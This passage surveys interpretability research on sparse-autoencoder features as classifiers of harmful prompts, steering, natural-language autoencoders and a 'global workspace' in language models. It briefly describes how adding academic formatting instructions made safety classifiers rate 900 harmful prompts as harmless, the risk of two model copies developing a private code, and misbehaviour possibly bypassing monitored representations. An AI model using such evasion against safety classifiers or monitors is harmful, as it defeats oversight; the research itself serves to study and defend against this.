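Features did better in an earlier Anthropic experiment, which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues describe in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect harmful questions about biological weapons. On several other synthetic datasets, features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations. The largest reported advantage, 0.96 for features against 0.90 for raw activations, came when the researchers translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them as strings of letters and digits. But raw activations did better on a "human" dataset.

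Part of the disagreement with the later studies comes from how the classifiers combined values across tokens. Bricken and colleagues took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. They also took the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations, but this was a weak baseline because a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own.

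Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary probes beat probes on raw activations on 2.2 per cent of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when only the dictionary probes could use the whole prompt. When the researchers gave the raw activations a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the dictionary probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

The dictionaries also differed in their training data. The Anthropic team added extra biology text to theirs, so they probably had more features for biology, as O'Neill and colleagues' dictionaries did for medicine. This may help explain why the Anthropic features still worked in other languages while the "living room" feature didn't, but nobody has tested the two kinds of dictionary on the same task.

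Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activations. They suspected that shrinkage had left a little of every feature in the error. Whatever the cause, the features and the error can contain the same information, so a dictionary can match the raw activations on a task even if its error contains a lot of relevant information.

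### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind result shows about dictionaries. He expected that probes on a few features might not generalise much better than ordinary probes even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into concepts people could understand. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than how well the dictionary splits activations. The DeepMind team replied that they would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but that a large gap suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts.

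Another commenter argued that a network's own concept of harm may differ from the one in the labels, so a feature could match the network's concept exactly and still misclassify some prompts. A fairer test might be whether features predict what the network does next, such as refusing a request. This is a reasonable objection to tests of single features, but it doesn't explain the loss from the full reconstruction. The raw activations contained information that separated the unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly, and some of it was missing from the reconstruction or harder for a linear probe to use.

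Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend dictionaries more broadly in *Position*. They argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which someone names a concept in advance, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model more flattering. For such tasks, people can collect labelled examples or write an instruction. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it provides a list of candidates without labelled examples.

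For example, a dictionary trained on speeches in the US Congress has features for postal reform, tax cuts for the wealthy and criticism of Congress for doing nothing. A political scientist can check which features are more common in one party's speeches and so find differences between the parties that nobody had proposed. Researchers can search news headlines in the same way for concepts that predict how many readers engage with a headline. Peng and colleagues also count the findings about how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes and adds numbers as discoveries of this kind.

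The groups that reported negative results also found features useful for discovery. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have separated the two sets by punctuation. They corrected this before running the main comparison, so the dictionary contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

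Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting instructions that their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts by adding such instructions, and both the feature-based and raw-activation classifiers then rated almost all 900 as harmless. Phrases they found by examining individual coordinates of the raw activations were far less effective.

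Simpler methods can sometimes find the same things. A feature for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset, and the majority vote of three language models later differed from 25 per cent of its labels. But logistic regression flagged mislabelled sentences too. The researchers could also use a linear probe to find misleading punctuation, by running it on a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

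Searching a dictionary for unknown concepts can't reveal one that has no feature. Even when the right features exist, people may struggle to find them among the others. A conversation can activate thousands to millions of features, many of which track syntax or particular words. In June 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before training the dictionary. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged dictionary had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But the averaged features were enough to pick the right turn out of ten only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95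 per cent for ordinary features, so averaging loses detail.

### Which features change what a model does

Researchers often want to change a network's behaviour as well as monitor it. One way is steering, in which they strengthen or weaken a feature and observe the effect on the output. Features compare poorly with other methods here too. Peng and colleagues cite a test by Wu and colleagues in which a model had to include a given concept in its answers. Prompting and fine-tuning both did better than steering with SAE features.

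It can be difficult to choose the right feature. In May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner at Anthropic asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". They responded to similar text and promoted similar words, but suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second turned out to concern the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

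The difference was visible in the later features that each one influenced. To see whether this information helps in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group's features by how likely they were to have an effect. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

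| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing. The researchers had chosen groups of features that looked alike, so descriptions may be more informative for most features. But someone who finds several plausible features for a concept such as deception faces the same problem. Even with all the information, Claude's rankings were far from reliable.

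### Explaining an activation in words

Some newer methods avoid a fixed list of features altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

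‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The design resembles an SAE's, with a paragraph of English in place of a list of feature strengths.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the two copies could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the bullet points carried information. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that had produced each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its earlier writing style. After training on the summaries alone, the method explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent in three Claude models.

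Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so a private code can't account for much of it. Editing an explanation also changed the model's behaviour as expected. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, then rebuilt the activation from both the original and the edited text. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

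A score of 60 to 80 per cent measures something different from the 65 per cent of variance that Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained. The reconstructor is itself most of a language model, so if the verbaliser could recover the original passage and copy it out, the reconstructor could process it as the original model had and rebuild the activation almost perfectly. The text would then explain nothing about what the model had computed. A high score shows that the text contains enough information for another network to rebuild the activation, but not that it describes a mechanism.

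The explanations also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentioned. Removing true statements from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

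### A small part of the activity with a large effect

A study Anthropic published in July 2026 is directly relevant to what a percentage of variance means. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing continues automatically. For example, brain circuits adjust your posture as you read (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

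The researchers measured how a small change to an activation h in one layer affects the final-layer activations at the same token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. If U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each possible token, then

scores = U J h

Each row of UJ is a direction that tends to make the model output one particular token, now or later. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one context. The researchers then approximated each activation with a sparse sum of these directions, usually at most 25, and called this part its J-space component. In effect, the method uses a dictionary whose directions come from the model's own calculations and are already labeled with words.

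The J-space component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained. To find out what it does, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into its J-space component, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped in another concept's J-space component, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

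The same component was important for reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, although that part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent. When the researchers also stopped that change from affecting the J-space in later layers, the figure fell to 6 per cent.

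Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the answer to Victor Hugo, but with the same replacement the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Line breaks gave a similar result. When the model was just continuing a text, its J-space contained no character count, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, the count appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

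Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unspoken step. It barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and the model remained fluent.

These results make it hard to treat the variance a dictionary explains as the share of computation it explains. A dictionary could reconstruct everything except the J-space component, explain roughly 90 per cent of the variance and still miss the step from "spins webs" to "spider". A perfect account of that component would explain little of the variance but cover most of what the model can report and much of its reasoning on such questions. It would leave out the processing that keeps a passage in Spanish or breaks a line in the right place. The share of computation explained therefore depends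 on which of the model's abilities someone wants to understand.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE features lay close to the J-space. The others mostly handled low-level syntax and bookkeeping, so a researcher could explain most of a dictionary's features and still learn little about how the model reasons.

The boundary between the two kinds of processing is approximate. The method has one direction per token, so it splits a concept such as "prompt injection" into separate words and may miss concepts that no single token expresses. It also finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, which may be a property of the model or a limitation of the method. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global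 workspace?*, discuss the comparison with the brain from the perspective of the neuroscientific theory. They corresponded with the Anthropic team during the work, and the team ran some of the later experiments in response to their questions.
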